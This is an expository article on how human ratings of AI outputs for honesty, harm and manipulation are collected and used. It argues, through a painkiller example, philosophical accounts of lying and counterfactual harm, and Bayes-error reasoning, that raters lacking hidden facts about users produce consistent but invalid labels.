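# Can Human Raters Judge Honesty, Harm and Manipulation When They Cannot See the Consequences?

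## How a human judgment becomes an evaluation label

Developers and researchers test AI systems partly by asking people to judge what the systems write. A person who does this, whether a crowd worker paid by the item or a physician, is a *rater*. The rater's recorded verdict on an output ("honest", "harmful", "manipulative", or a number on a scale) is a *label*. People compare models using scores built from labels, and developers also use labels to train new models.

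*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 81% scored at least part of the test by exact match with a known answer, 17.1% used a language model as the judge, and only 13.0% used human ratings. But there is no answer key for whether a piece of advice was harmful or a sales pitch manipulative, so someone has to judge. The correct label can depend on facts outside the transcript, such as what the speaker believed, who the user was, what the user did next, and what would have happened otherwise. A *hidden fact* is one that bears on the correct label but is missing from what the rater sees.

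Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a common painkiller is all right for a sore knee, and the assistant says it is fine. That answer is good for most people who could send the same message, but the painkiller may cause bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner, a medicine that slows clotting. This user takes one but did not mention it because she did not know it mattered.

### From output to label

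*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes four stages that most labelling projects share: designing the task, choosing raters and collecting their ratings, assessing the quality of the ratings, and either repairing them or settling on a final set. It draws on 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on such projects. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose models came before ChatGPT, is a useful example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the steps in detail, including one that the team abandoned.

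The team started mostly from prompts that customers had typed into a trial interface. It took no more than 200 from any one customer and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts, which helps protect privacy but also leaves raters knowing less about who is asking. The models then produced several replies to each prompt. For the knee question, the rater would have seen the question and those replies, but nothing that happened afterwards.

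About 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, rated the replies using a written guideline. For the final evaluations, the guideline defined a harmless output by its effects, as one that "should not cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people", or damage to property, the environment or important institutions. The raters had only text from which to judge those effects. When two replies were harmful in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task in the real world, and mark a tie if the task did not make that clear.

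The team had already run into this problem. Earlier in the project raters also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and put narrower ones in its place: is the output inappropriate for a customer assistant, does it denigrate a protected class, does it contain sexual or violent content? A careful reader can answer those from the page, more or less. The painkiller reply passes all of them. (The form also had a yes-or-no box for "gives harmful advice", where the rater is back to guessing about the owner of the knee.)

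Many projects then merge several ratings of each item into one label by keeping the majority verdict. Others have experts write a "gold" label and treat it as the truth. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A crowd of 123 raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply with yes, no or unsure. One safety expert also gave each conversation a single label, which five more experts checked. The crowd majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the crowd said safe and the experts said unsafe, and in 4% it was the reverse. Crowd raters answered "unsure" 6.2% of the time, but the merged label records only safe or unsafe.

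A merged label can end up in a benchmark score, for instance the percentage of a model's replies that raters called harmful. It can go into the test set for an automated judge. Or it can help to train a model. In the InstructGPT project raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the team used every pair in the ranking to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives a reply a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the training pushes down the quantity

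$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns a difference between two scores into a probability that a rater would prefer the one reply to the other. The quantity is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher. The formula has room for a prompt and a reply and for nothing else. Two users who send the same sentence about a sore knee, and get the same reply, produce the same $r$, whatever is in their medicine cabinets.

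### Knowing the concept and knowing the facts

To label the painkiller reply correctly, a rater has to know the relevant facts and how the concept of harm applies to them. A rater can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A pharmacist is excellent at applying the concept, and she knows, as a layperson may not, that this painkiller and blood thinners mix badly. But she doesn't know what this user takes. Better training and a clearer guideline would help a weak rater apply the concept, but they wouldn't supply that missing fact. The InstructGPT paper makes a related point about intentions. Its raters had not written the prompts, so they might have misjudged what a user wanted.

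The pharmacist can give a *conditional judgment*: the reply counts as harmful if the user takes a blood thinner, and does not if she takes nothing else. That is real knowledge, but someone still has to find out what this user takes before judging what happened to her. The pharmacist can also give a *process label*, which describes how the reply works on its reader. Here, the reply reassures the reader and gives her no reason to check anything. An *outcome label* records what the reply caused, such as a bleed. To give one, the pharmacist would have to hear from the user and, strictly, know whether the bleed would have happened anyway. Researchers can easily collect process labels and publish them in a column headed "harm", even though those labels don't record whether the reply caused any.

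Whether the heading is fair depends on the label's *validity*, the degree to which it measures the property it names. *Reliability* is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same answer. A rater who marks the painkiller reply "harmless" in March and again in June is reliable, but both labels are wrong for the user who takes a blood thinner. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error, which varies from one rating to the next, lowers reliability, while systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time, lowers validity. Hiring more raters averages out the random error but not the systematic error. A benchmark can therefore produce consistent scores while missing part of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

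Harvey and colleagues borrow a four-step sequence from the social sciences: define the concept, build an instrument to measure it, apply the instrument, and question the results. The sequence helps locate the fault in the painkiller case. The definition may be good, and the rater may fill in the form exactly as the guideline asks, but the instrument is at fault because a rater who sees only a transcript cannot record what is in the user's blood. Researchers carry out the last step inconsistently. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues also give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept whose definition is contested, so the first step is often shaky too.

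### Missing facts, clashing values and carelessness

When a label looks wrong or raters disagree, a project has to find out why before it can respond usefully. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes. *Error* means the rater did not follow the instructions, and *ambiguity* means the instructions do not settle the answer. *Subjectivity* means the answer depends on the rater's own values or beliefs. *Impossibility* means the data do not contain enough information to settle the label, as when a relevant fact is hidden.

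A careless rater might skim past a line in which the user did mention her blood thinner. Retraining the rater, giving feedback or dropping the rater helps in that case. Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Two raters may both know that the painkiller will hurt a small share of the people who get this reply, but one finds that acceptable for such a common medicine and the other wants a warning every time. No further fact about the user would resolve their disagreement, so whoever runs the project has to write down which standard the label follows, or keep both answers. When a fact is hidden from the raters, they need to be given it, because neither retraining them nor rewriting the standard will supply it.

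Harvey and colleagues list two remedies for impossibility, re-processing the data and filtering it. Re-processing helps if the project had the context and removed it, for example by showing raters only the last turn of a conversation in which the user had earlier listed her medicines, but it cannot restore context that nobody recorded. Filtering discards the items that raters cannot settle. This would leave cleaner labels that cover less, and with health advice the discarded items would include many of those one most wants to know about.

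Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also be unfair to raters. Harvey and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw managers treat disagreement as error and refuse to pay large numbers of raters, when disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or insufficient data. Asking the same rater twice can help tell the causes apart. Inattention and fatigue produce random disagreement, according to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), whereas a rater with a firm view tends to give the same answer again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a check.

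How often raters disagree because they lack a fact depends on the subject. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports work by Sandri and colleagues (2023), who sorted disagreements over offensive language into sloppy rating, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause. Even there, raters sometimes need a fact they don't have. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Missing facts probably cause a larger share of disagreements about medical advice, since the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Counting disagreements would not show how often facts are missing, though, because raters who all lack the same fact may well agree.

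Sometimes a rater notices that context matters, but the form has no option for saying so. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people judge AI-generated images, including one made from a prompt about red paint over a sleeping man. Raters ticked "violent" 28 times as a reason for their judgment of that image. In the optional comment box, which a tally of ticks leaves out, one person wrote that the description said paint, that some people could see the picture as violent, and that it needed context. The form used in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), another study of image safety, did a little better because it let raters skip an item and give as their reason that they lacked the relevant cultural context.

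A form that allows only one answer loses information too. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) contrast it with a form on which raters tick every answer they find reasonable. The pharmacist would tick both "harmful" and "harmless" on that form. If she has to choose one, she may pick "harmless" because most users will be fine, and her answer then looks the same as that of a rater who has never heard of blood thinners. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, their single answers aren't enough to work out which answers they found reasonable, unless the form offers a separate option (such as "maybe") for each combination.

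### Automated judges and the labels behind them

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use an automated judge, a language model that reads the output together with rating instructions and returns a label. To check a judge, researchers usually have several people rate each item in a test set, merge their ratings into gold labels and count how often the judge agrees with them. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for users of such judges, calls the scores valid when one can meaningfully interpret them in terms of the defined concept. Agreement with people is at best indirect evidence of validity, and only if the human ratings are themselves valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that they might not be.

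If the painkiller reply goes into the test set, its gold label will be "harmless", because the raters did not know about the blood thinner. A judge then gets a point for returning "harmless" and loses one for the better answer, "depends on what else the user takes". Anyone who picks or tunes judges by this score will tend to get judges with the raters' blind spot, and can then run them on far more outputs than the raters could have read.

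Guerdan and colleagues show that information discarded by a rating form can affect which model is chosen as a judge. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using online comments whose published ratings combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many of the people in that combined category would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several shares. At 20% or below, the judge ranked first by the usual agreement score was also the best at reproducing human decisions about what to allow and what to suppress. At 30%, the top-ranked judge reproduced 55% of those decisions, while another reproduced 84%. The shares are assumptions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

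Using expert raters does not remove the problem. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese-language medical benchmark, compares how a group of 90 physicians and a group of 45 judged whether replies met written criteria, using 82,500 matched decisions per group. It then uses the agreement between physicians as the realistic standard for its automated judge. This is a careful test of whether software reads medical text as doctors do. But the physicians and the judge all grade replies to the same written cases, so none of them has access to facts that a case leaves out.

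There is also reason to doubt that judges track the concept even when the text contains what they need. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports tests of seven judges in four domains using small edits to the text. The verdict should have changed only when an edit altered the quality being judged. Where judges met a threshold of 0.90 for keeping the verdict when they should, they scored 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 on changing it when they should. The paper also reports that models restricted to the surface form of the text could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. This does not prove that the voters relied on surface form, because better answers may also look better and guessing already gets a fair share of two-way choices right. Still, a judge that had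 learned only surface features could agree with those voters about two-thirds of the time.

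## The facts that decide whether something is honest, harmful or manipulative

A rater judging the assistant's answer about the painkiller for honesty, harm and manipulation would need different facts to settle each judgment. Philosophers have long argued over how to define these concepts, and much of the argument is about which facts count.

### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition on which a liar states something she believes to be false so that the person she is addressing will believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes and intends. A pharmacist who mistakenly believed the painkiller was fine, and told the woman with the sore knee so, would have said something false without lying.

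A liar can also say something true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, where the guards arrest him. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although he did not deceive the guards about where the comrade was.

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but you have been deceived only if you end up with a false belief. On the traditional definition, the deceiver must also cause that belief intentionally, knowing or believing it to be false. The deceiver can do this without saying anything false. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. She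 has deceived John if he concludes that they haven't met, but has only tried to if he concludes nothing. A rater who reads only her reply doesn't know about the date or what John concluded.

Some philosophers reject parts of these definitions. Suppose a guilty witness denies the crime despite overwhelming evidence, expecting nobody to believe him. Several writers call this a lie even though he doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but their definitions still require that the speaker not believe what he says. One proposed definition of deception covers a man who convinces a woman that a bridge is safe when he has no opinion about whether it is. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her, because he didn't believe what he got her to believe. That case may be the closest to a language model, if models have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

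At a minimum, an honest speaker does not lie or try to deceive. So a rater who only checks whether a reply is true has judged its accuracy but not whether the speaker was honest.

### Does a lie have to be false?

Most philosophers think, as the traditional definition implies, that the prisoner in Sartre's story lied. Turri and Turri (2015), in *The Truth about Lying*, tested whether ordinary people would agree. They gave 170 people a story in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house. In one version, he tries to mislead the agents by saying that she is at the grocery store, which is where she happens to be. In the other, he honestly but wrongly tells them that she is at her brother's. Of those who read the dishonest but true statement, 78.3% judged that Jacob had lied or had not told the truth, compared with 8% of those who read the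 honest but false one.

That seems to support the traditional definition, but Turri and Turri suspected that people were answering from Jacob's point of view, or were calling him a liar to show disapproval. They repeated the study with 167 new people and four possible answers that separated what Jacob tried to do from whether he managed it. For the dishonest but true statement, 88% chose "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and only 2 of 41 people called it a successful lie. In another experiment, 80 people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied" to describe Jacob. Only 10% of those who read the true statement said that he actually did. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

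Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) blamed the answer options. To people who think a lie can be true, it makes little sense to say that someone tried to lie and failed, so they may take the question to be about whether Jacob managed to say something false. When the researchers repeated both experiments and added to each option that his statement had turned out to be true, 72% and 81% said that he lied. They also used the try-and-fail format for a man who makes a promise and later fails to keep it. Most people picked "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had clearly made one. In follow-up work, 266 people who had said that a speaker "thinks she lied but did not actually lie" then classified their own answers, and 58% chose "did lie".

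Most adults therefore probably think a lie can be true. Young children may see it differently. *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, a study of 194 children, found that 5- and 6-year-olds were more likely than 9- and 10-year-olds to call false statements lies.

The dispute also matters for labelling. For almost the same story, a change in the answer options cut the share of people who called Jacob's statement a lie from nearly 80% to 10% or less, and a further change reversed most of that drop. These people knew from the story what Jacob believed and where Mary was. A rater with a transcript usually has to guess what the speaker believed, and the wording of the form can affect the rater's answer just as much.

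### Harm and what would have happened otherwise

On the leading account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the *counterfactual comparative account*, because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. For an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

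$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a *default action* to compare with, $y^*$ runs over the outcomes that the default might have led to, and $U$ measures how good things are for the person. The "max" drops the cases in which she would have done no better. (The original has an integral, which becomes this sum when one can list the outcomes.)

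Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman with the sore knee took the painkiller and had a bleed, which puts her at 0.2 on a scale where good health is 1. If the default is that the assistant tells her to ask a pharmacist first, she would have had a 90% chance of staying well and a 10% chance of bleeding anyway. The harm is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the default is silence, there is a 75% chance that she would have taken the pills in her cupboard without asking anyone, so the harm falls to 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, even though the reply and the bleed are the same. The transcript contains the action and part of the circumstances, but not the outcome or the probabilities, and somebody has to choose the default.

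The account has trouble with *pre-emption*, where a bad event prevents a worse one. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, discusses a case in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher. Knight has been in anger management, and without it he would have torn the man apart. The account implies that Knight did not harm the philosopher, because the philosopher is better off than he would otherwise have been. This is hard to accept. The philosopher Ben Bradley thought such problems serious enough that moral theory should stop using the notion of harm. Immerman instead proposes comparing the choking with Knight doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that this comparison fails when someone does several things at once.

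Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) repair the account in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* with a more careful definition of causing. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so by their definition the heart attack caused his death.

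Beckers and colleagues add a second condition for harm: the person must end up below a *default utility*, a baseline level of well-being. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, Robin misses out, but Batman has not harmed him because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. An American waiter who gets no tip is harmed, because waiters there rely on tips. The causal structure is the same in both cases and only the baseline differs. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing the baseline, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

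Whether harm is measured against a default action or a default utility can change the verdict. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is much worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor followed them. Beckers and colleagues think that she clearly harmed the patient. An assistant that tells a stranger what most pharmacists would tell a stranger is in the doctor's position. So even if a project has every fact about the user's bleed, it still has to state what it is comparing the reply with.

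### Why nobody observes the comparison

A rater could learn about the bleed from a follow-up call to the user, but not what would have happened if the assistant had answered differently, because each user gets one answer at a given moment and experiences only its consequences. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because of it, researchers cannot simply count the people whom an intervention made worse off.

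Even a randomised trial may not reveal that a treatment kills people who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% again survive, but half of those it kills, 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment. A trial of either drug against no treatment would show 80% survival with the drug and 50% without it.

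Let $Y_0=1$ mean that a patient survives untreated and $Y_a=1$ that the same patient survives with the drug. The share of patients who die of a drug and would have lived without it must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\,P(Y_0=1)-P(Y_a=1)\}\;\le\;P(Y_0=1,\,Y_a=0)\;\le\;\min\{P(Y_0=1),\,P(Y_a=0)\}$$

With these numbers, the share lies between 0 and 20%, and the trial cannot narrow it further. Both true values, 0 for the gentle drug and 10% for the drastic one, fall within that range. Kallus works out the tightest bounds that data allow and shows that they narrow as researchers sort people by known characteristics. For the painkiller, the obvious characteristic is whether the user takes a blood thinner.

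Other kinds of data can also narrow the range. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) examines a disputed medical example in which the trial alone puts the lowest possible share at 0, and data from outside the trial raise that minimum to 0.21. The paper also argues that the extra data settle the exact share only because outcomes in the example follow a hidden deterministic pattern, which we can't assume in other cases.

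There may be no fact about whether an act caused harm. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. He takes this as a reason to reject the counterfactual account, which defines harm by that comparison. Anyone who accepts his premise but keeps the account would have to say that many harm labels have no correct value, however much the rater knows.

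### Two readings of manipulation

"Manipulation" can mean a way of influencing people or a successful influence. "That was a manipulative thing to say" can be true of a remark that had no effect on anyone, while "She manipulated him into signing" implies that he signed. A rating form that has a box for "manipulative" but no definition leaves unclear which meaning raters should use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *The Ethics of Manipulation* groups accounts of how manipulation works into three families, in which it bypasses the target's reason, tricks him into a mistake, or puts pressure on him that falls short of coercion. A process label records some of these features, such as an appeal to fear, but the text alone is often not enough to identify manipulation. "If you wait another month you may regret it" is good advice from a doctor who has seen a worrying scan, but manipulation from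 a salesman who knows that waiting is harmless. The difference lies in whether the warning is true and what the speaker believes.

Robert Noggle has proposed that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator regards as the right ones. If he is correct, a frightened friend who exaggerates a danger but believes the exaggeration is not manipulating anyone, so a rater would have to know whether the friend was sincere to judge the case.

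To call manipulation successful, the rater also needs to know that it caused the hearer to change his mind or behaviour. A man who signs a contract after an hour of pressure may have decided the week before to sign it. Here too, nobody observes what he would have done without the pressure.

### Knowing a word without knowing where it applies

A competent speaker of English may not always be able to tell whether "harmful" applies, even though she knows the word. Hilary Putnam gave a famous argument for this sort of view in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A traveller from Earth in 1750 could not have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that her word "water" still did not apply to the other liquid, because it referred to the stuff in the lakes at home, whatever that turned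 out to be.

Tyler Burge, in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), described a man who has talked sensibly about his arthritis for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction when his doctor tells him so. Burge argued that the content of the man's belief depends on how the people around him, including experts, use the word.

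A rater who thinks that psychological distress never counts as harm resembles Burge's patient, while the pharmacist who does not know about the blood thinner is more like the traveller. The comparison is imperfect because "harmful" does not name a substance, and "counterfeit" is a closer match. A cashier may know what "counterfeit" means and still accept a perfect forgery, because whether a note is counterfeit depends on who printed it.

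A competent speaker's judgment still has some value. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued in "Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation" (2001) that someone who grasps a concept can work out where it applies, if she has a full enough description of the world. Once the traveller learns the chemistry of the liquid in the lakes, she can tell what water is. If they are right, the pharmacist's conditional judgment about the painkiller uses the very ability that her grasp of "harmful" consists in. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) had denied that grasping a concept lets us work out where it applies by reasoning alone. But Chalmers and Jackson's claim is about an ideal reasoner. Jacob's story gave people every fact they needed, and their answers still changed with the options on the form. Judgments about described cases are good evidence, provided that the description includes the facts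 that decide the case and the question is a fair one.

### Whether "harmful" only means "risky"

An obvious reply is that when a safety team calls advice harmful, it may only mean the advice is dangerous to give. Drunk driving is dangerous even when the driver gets home safely. On this reading, the rater does not need to know what happened to the woman with the sore knee, because a sensible person can see the danger in the text.

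The formula from Richens and colleagues has room for both readings. *Actual harm* is $h(a,x,y)$, the harm given what happened. *Expected harm* averages it over the outcomes that might follow:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]=\sum_y P(y\mid a,x)\,h(a,x,y)$$

Expected harm suits many evaluations better than actual harm, because a developer has to decide what a model should say to everyone who might send a message before knowing the outcomes. Using expected harm also guards against outcome bias, the tendency to judge a reasonable decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

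But the probability in that formula is also a fact about the world. The risk of the painkiller reply depends on how many of the people who send that message take a blood thinner, how many of them follow the advice, and how much the painkiller raises their chance of a serious bleed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these are 2%, 50% and one percentage point. The reply then causes one extra bleed in 10,000 conversations. On a website for heart patients, where 40% of users take a blood thinner, the same reply would cause one in 500, which is twenty times the risk.

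Someone could instead define "harmful" as risky on the evidence the rater has. Then a careful rater is never wrong, but two careful raters with different evidence can give opposite labels and both be right. Such labels would measure how dangerous a reply looks to an informed reader, which is useful to know and may be what many harm labels do measure. Finding out whether the replies that look dangerous are the ones that hurt people would still require counting injuries.

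The objection is right that expected harm depends on facts about groups of people. Researchers can collect these facts from prescription records and trials, but they can't observe what would have happened to one user had the past been different. An expert will already know some of the group facts. General knowledge is nearly enough to judge advice to mix bleach with ammonia. The painkiller reply is harder to judge because most people could follow it safely, so the label depends on how many could not.

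The table sets each concept against the facts that bear on it. The last column includes what would have happened otherwise.

| Concept | Wording | Speaker's state | Truth of the claim | Effect on the hearer | Later consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes, there must be a statement | Yes, belief and, on the traditional view, intention to deceive | No, though Turri and Turri disagree | No | No |
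| Deceiving | Not always, since silence can deceive | Yes, on the traditional view | The statement can be true, but the resulting belief must be false | Yes, a false belief | No |
| Manipulation as a way of influencing | Yes | Yes, on many accounts | Often | No | No |
| Manipulation as successful influence | Yes | Yes, on many accounts | Often | Yes, a change that the manipulation caused | Only if the influence aimed at a later act |
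| Actual harm | Only through its effects | No | Only through its effects | Usually, because harm from advice comes through what the hearer does | Yes, for this person |
| Expected harm | Only through its effects | No | Only through its effects | Yes, how many people would act on the reply | Yes, how often harm would follow and how bad it would be |

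## How raters fill in missing facts, and why agreement does not show they are right

The woman with the sore knee did not mention her blood thinner, but the rater who reads her transcript still has to choose a label. So the rater guesses, perhaps assuming she is a healthy adult who takes no other medicines. The label depends on both the text and that guess, but the form records only the label.

People often don't notice that they are guessing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side. These people felt as well informed as the control group and were more confident in their recommendation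 (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). In the control group, 55% recommended merging, and reading only one side moved that figure about 33 percentage points toward that side. Both one-sided groups expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them.

Some of the participants then read the arguments they had missed. About a third of them changed their recommendation, and average confidence fell slightly. These participants were not rating transcripts, and they had no reason to suspect that anyone had withheld arguments from them. A safety rater knows that she has never met the user, but she may still feel that she has read enough to judge.

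A little expertise can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* reports that brief exposure to medical information made people substantially overconfident when they matched symptoms to illnesses. In the first experiment, they were less accurate than both people who received no information and people who received more. The accuracy gap disappeared in a second experiment, in which participants could decide when to stop looking for evidence.

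In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters no longer have to guess the missing facts. They took questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" and added answers to follow-up questions, for instance that the user has high blood pressure. Three people compared each pair of replies, which came from one of three pairs of models. Without the added context, 66% to 71% of their judgments matched the majority for the item, depending on the pair of models. When raters saw the same replies with the context, 71% to 75% did, although none of the three increases was statistically significant on its own. In all three pairs, the context reversed which model automated judges preferred overall but did not change which model people preferred.

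But a language model had made up the context, and nobody knew whether the person who originally asked about coffee had high blood pressure. If the raters did agree more, it was because they were all assuming the same thing, and they would have agreed just as much if the assumption had been false.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose 1,000 users get the painkiller reply, and someone later finds out whom it harmed. (The numbers are invented, and the injury rates are far higher than real ones.) In 800 of the transcripts, the user mentions nothing unusual, and the reply harms 5% of those users. In the other 200, the user mentions that she bruises easily, which can be a sign of taking a blood thinner, and the reply harms 60%.

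Write $x$ for the text and $p(x)$ for the share of cases with text $x$ that are truly harmful. A rater who sees only $x$ cannot tell these cases apart. If she calls them all harmful, she is wrong about a share $1-p(x)$ of them, and if she calls them all harmless, she is wrong about a share $p(x)$. The best she can do is pick the label with the smaller error. Choosing at random between the labels gives an error somewhere in between. Averaged over all the texts, the lowest possible error is therefore

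$$\mathrm{Err}^*=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}\big]$$

Statisticians call this the *Bayes error*. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to Cover (1968). In the painkiller example, the Bayes error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 12%.

| The user mentions | Cases | Harmful cases | Best label | Harms missed | False alarms |
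|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 800 | 40 | Harmless | 40 | 0 |
| Easy bruising | 200 | 120 | Harmful | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | | 40 | 80 |

The best possible rater catches 120 of the 160 harms (75%) and clears 760 of the 840 harmless cases (90.5%). Her overall accuracy is 88%, only slightly better than the 84% she would get by marking every case harmless.

The formula counts a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which a safety team may not accept. A team that thinks missing a harm is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag all 1,000 replies. It would then miss no harms and raise 840 false alarms. A rater can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other, but no rule based on the text alone eliminates both.

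To see where the guess comes in, suppose that the painkiller harms 80% of the people who take a blood thinner and nobody else. Of the 200 users who bruise easily, 150 take one, and so do 50 of the other 800. Writing $f$ for the hidden fact, here whether the user takes a blood thinner,

$$p(x)=\sum_f P(f\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,f)$$

A good pharmacist knows the second factor, 80%, but has to guess the first. If she correctly guesses that 75% of the users who bruise easily take a blood thinner, she gets 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, and marks the reply harmful. An equally good pharmacist who guesses 50% gets 40% and marks it harmless. They disagree even though they know the same pharmacology and mean the same thing by "harmful".

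If the raters could see who takes a blood thinner, they would flag those 200 users and clear everyone else. They would catch all 160 harms and raise 40 false alarms, so the lowest possible error would fall from 12% to 4%.

### What agreement can show

If a thousand such raters label the thousand transcripts, they agree on every one and all make the same 120 errors. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a common statistic for agreement, is 1 here because the raters agree perfectly. It would be about 0 if they agreed no more than chance would produce. Alpha is calculated only from the raters' labels, so it does not measure whether those labels match what happened to the users.

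Disagreement is more informative about error than agreement, because raters can agree on every case and still be wrong about any number of them. If two psychiatrists give opposite yes-or-no answers to the same question about the same reply, and the question has a right answer, one of them is wrong. So if two raters disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one of them is wrong on 10% of cases or more.

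*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error from each item's true probability of having the label. For each item, the method takes the smaller of that probability and one minus that probability, then averages these values over the items. This estimate is correct on average. When nobody knows the true probabilities, researchers can substitute the share of raters who chose the label. Ushio and colleagues state that this substitution assumes each vote is an independent draw made with the true probability.

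For the estimate to be right in the painkiller example, 5% of the raters would have to call the reply harmful when the user mentions nothing unusual. But careful raters all mark it harmless, because it probably is. The share of "harmful" votes is then 0 for those transcripts and 1 for the transcripts that mention bruising, so the estimated lowest possible error is zero, although the true figure is 12%.

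The estimate can also be too high. Ushio and colleagues discuss CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs whose original labels in effect came from the pictures before they were shrunk. A later project asked about 50 people to label each shrunken picture. Their votes implied a lowest possible error higher than the error an image model had already achieved, which would be impossible if both figures referred to the same task. The people were unsure because the pictures were tiny, so their votes measured how hard the shrunken pictures were to recognise.

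### Pooling what raters know

Adding raters reduces errors caused by carelessness. In Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a group votes between two options, and each member independently picks the better one with the same probability, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the group grows. The 120 unavoidable errors remain however large the group is, because every careful rater votes the wrong way in those cases.

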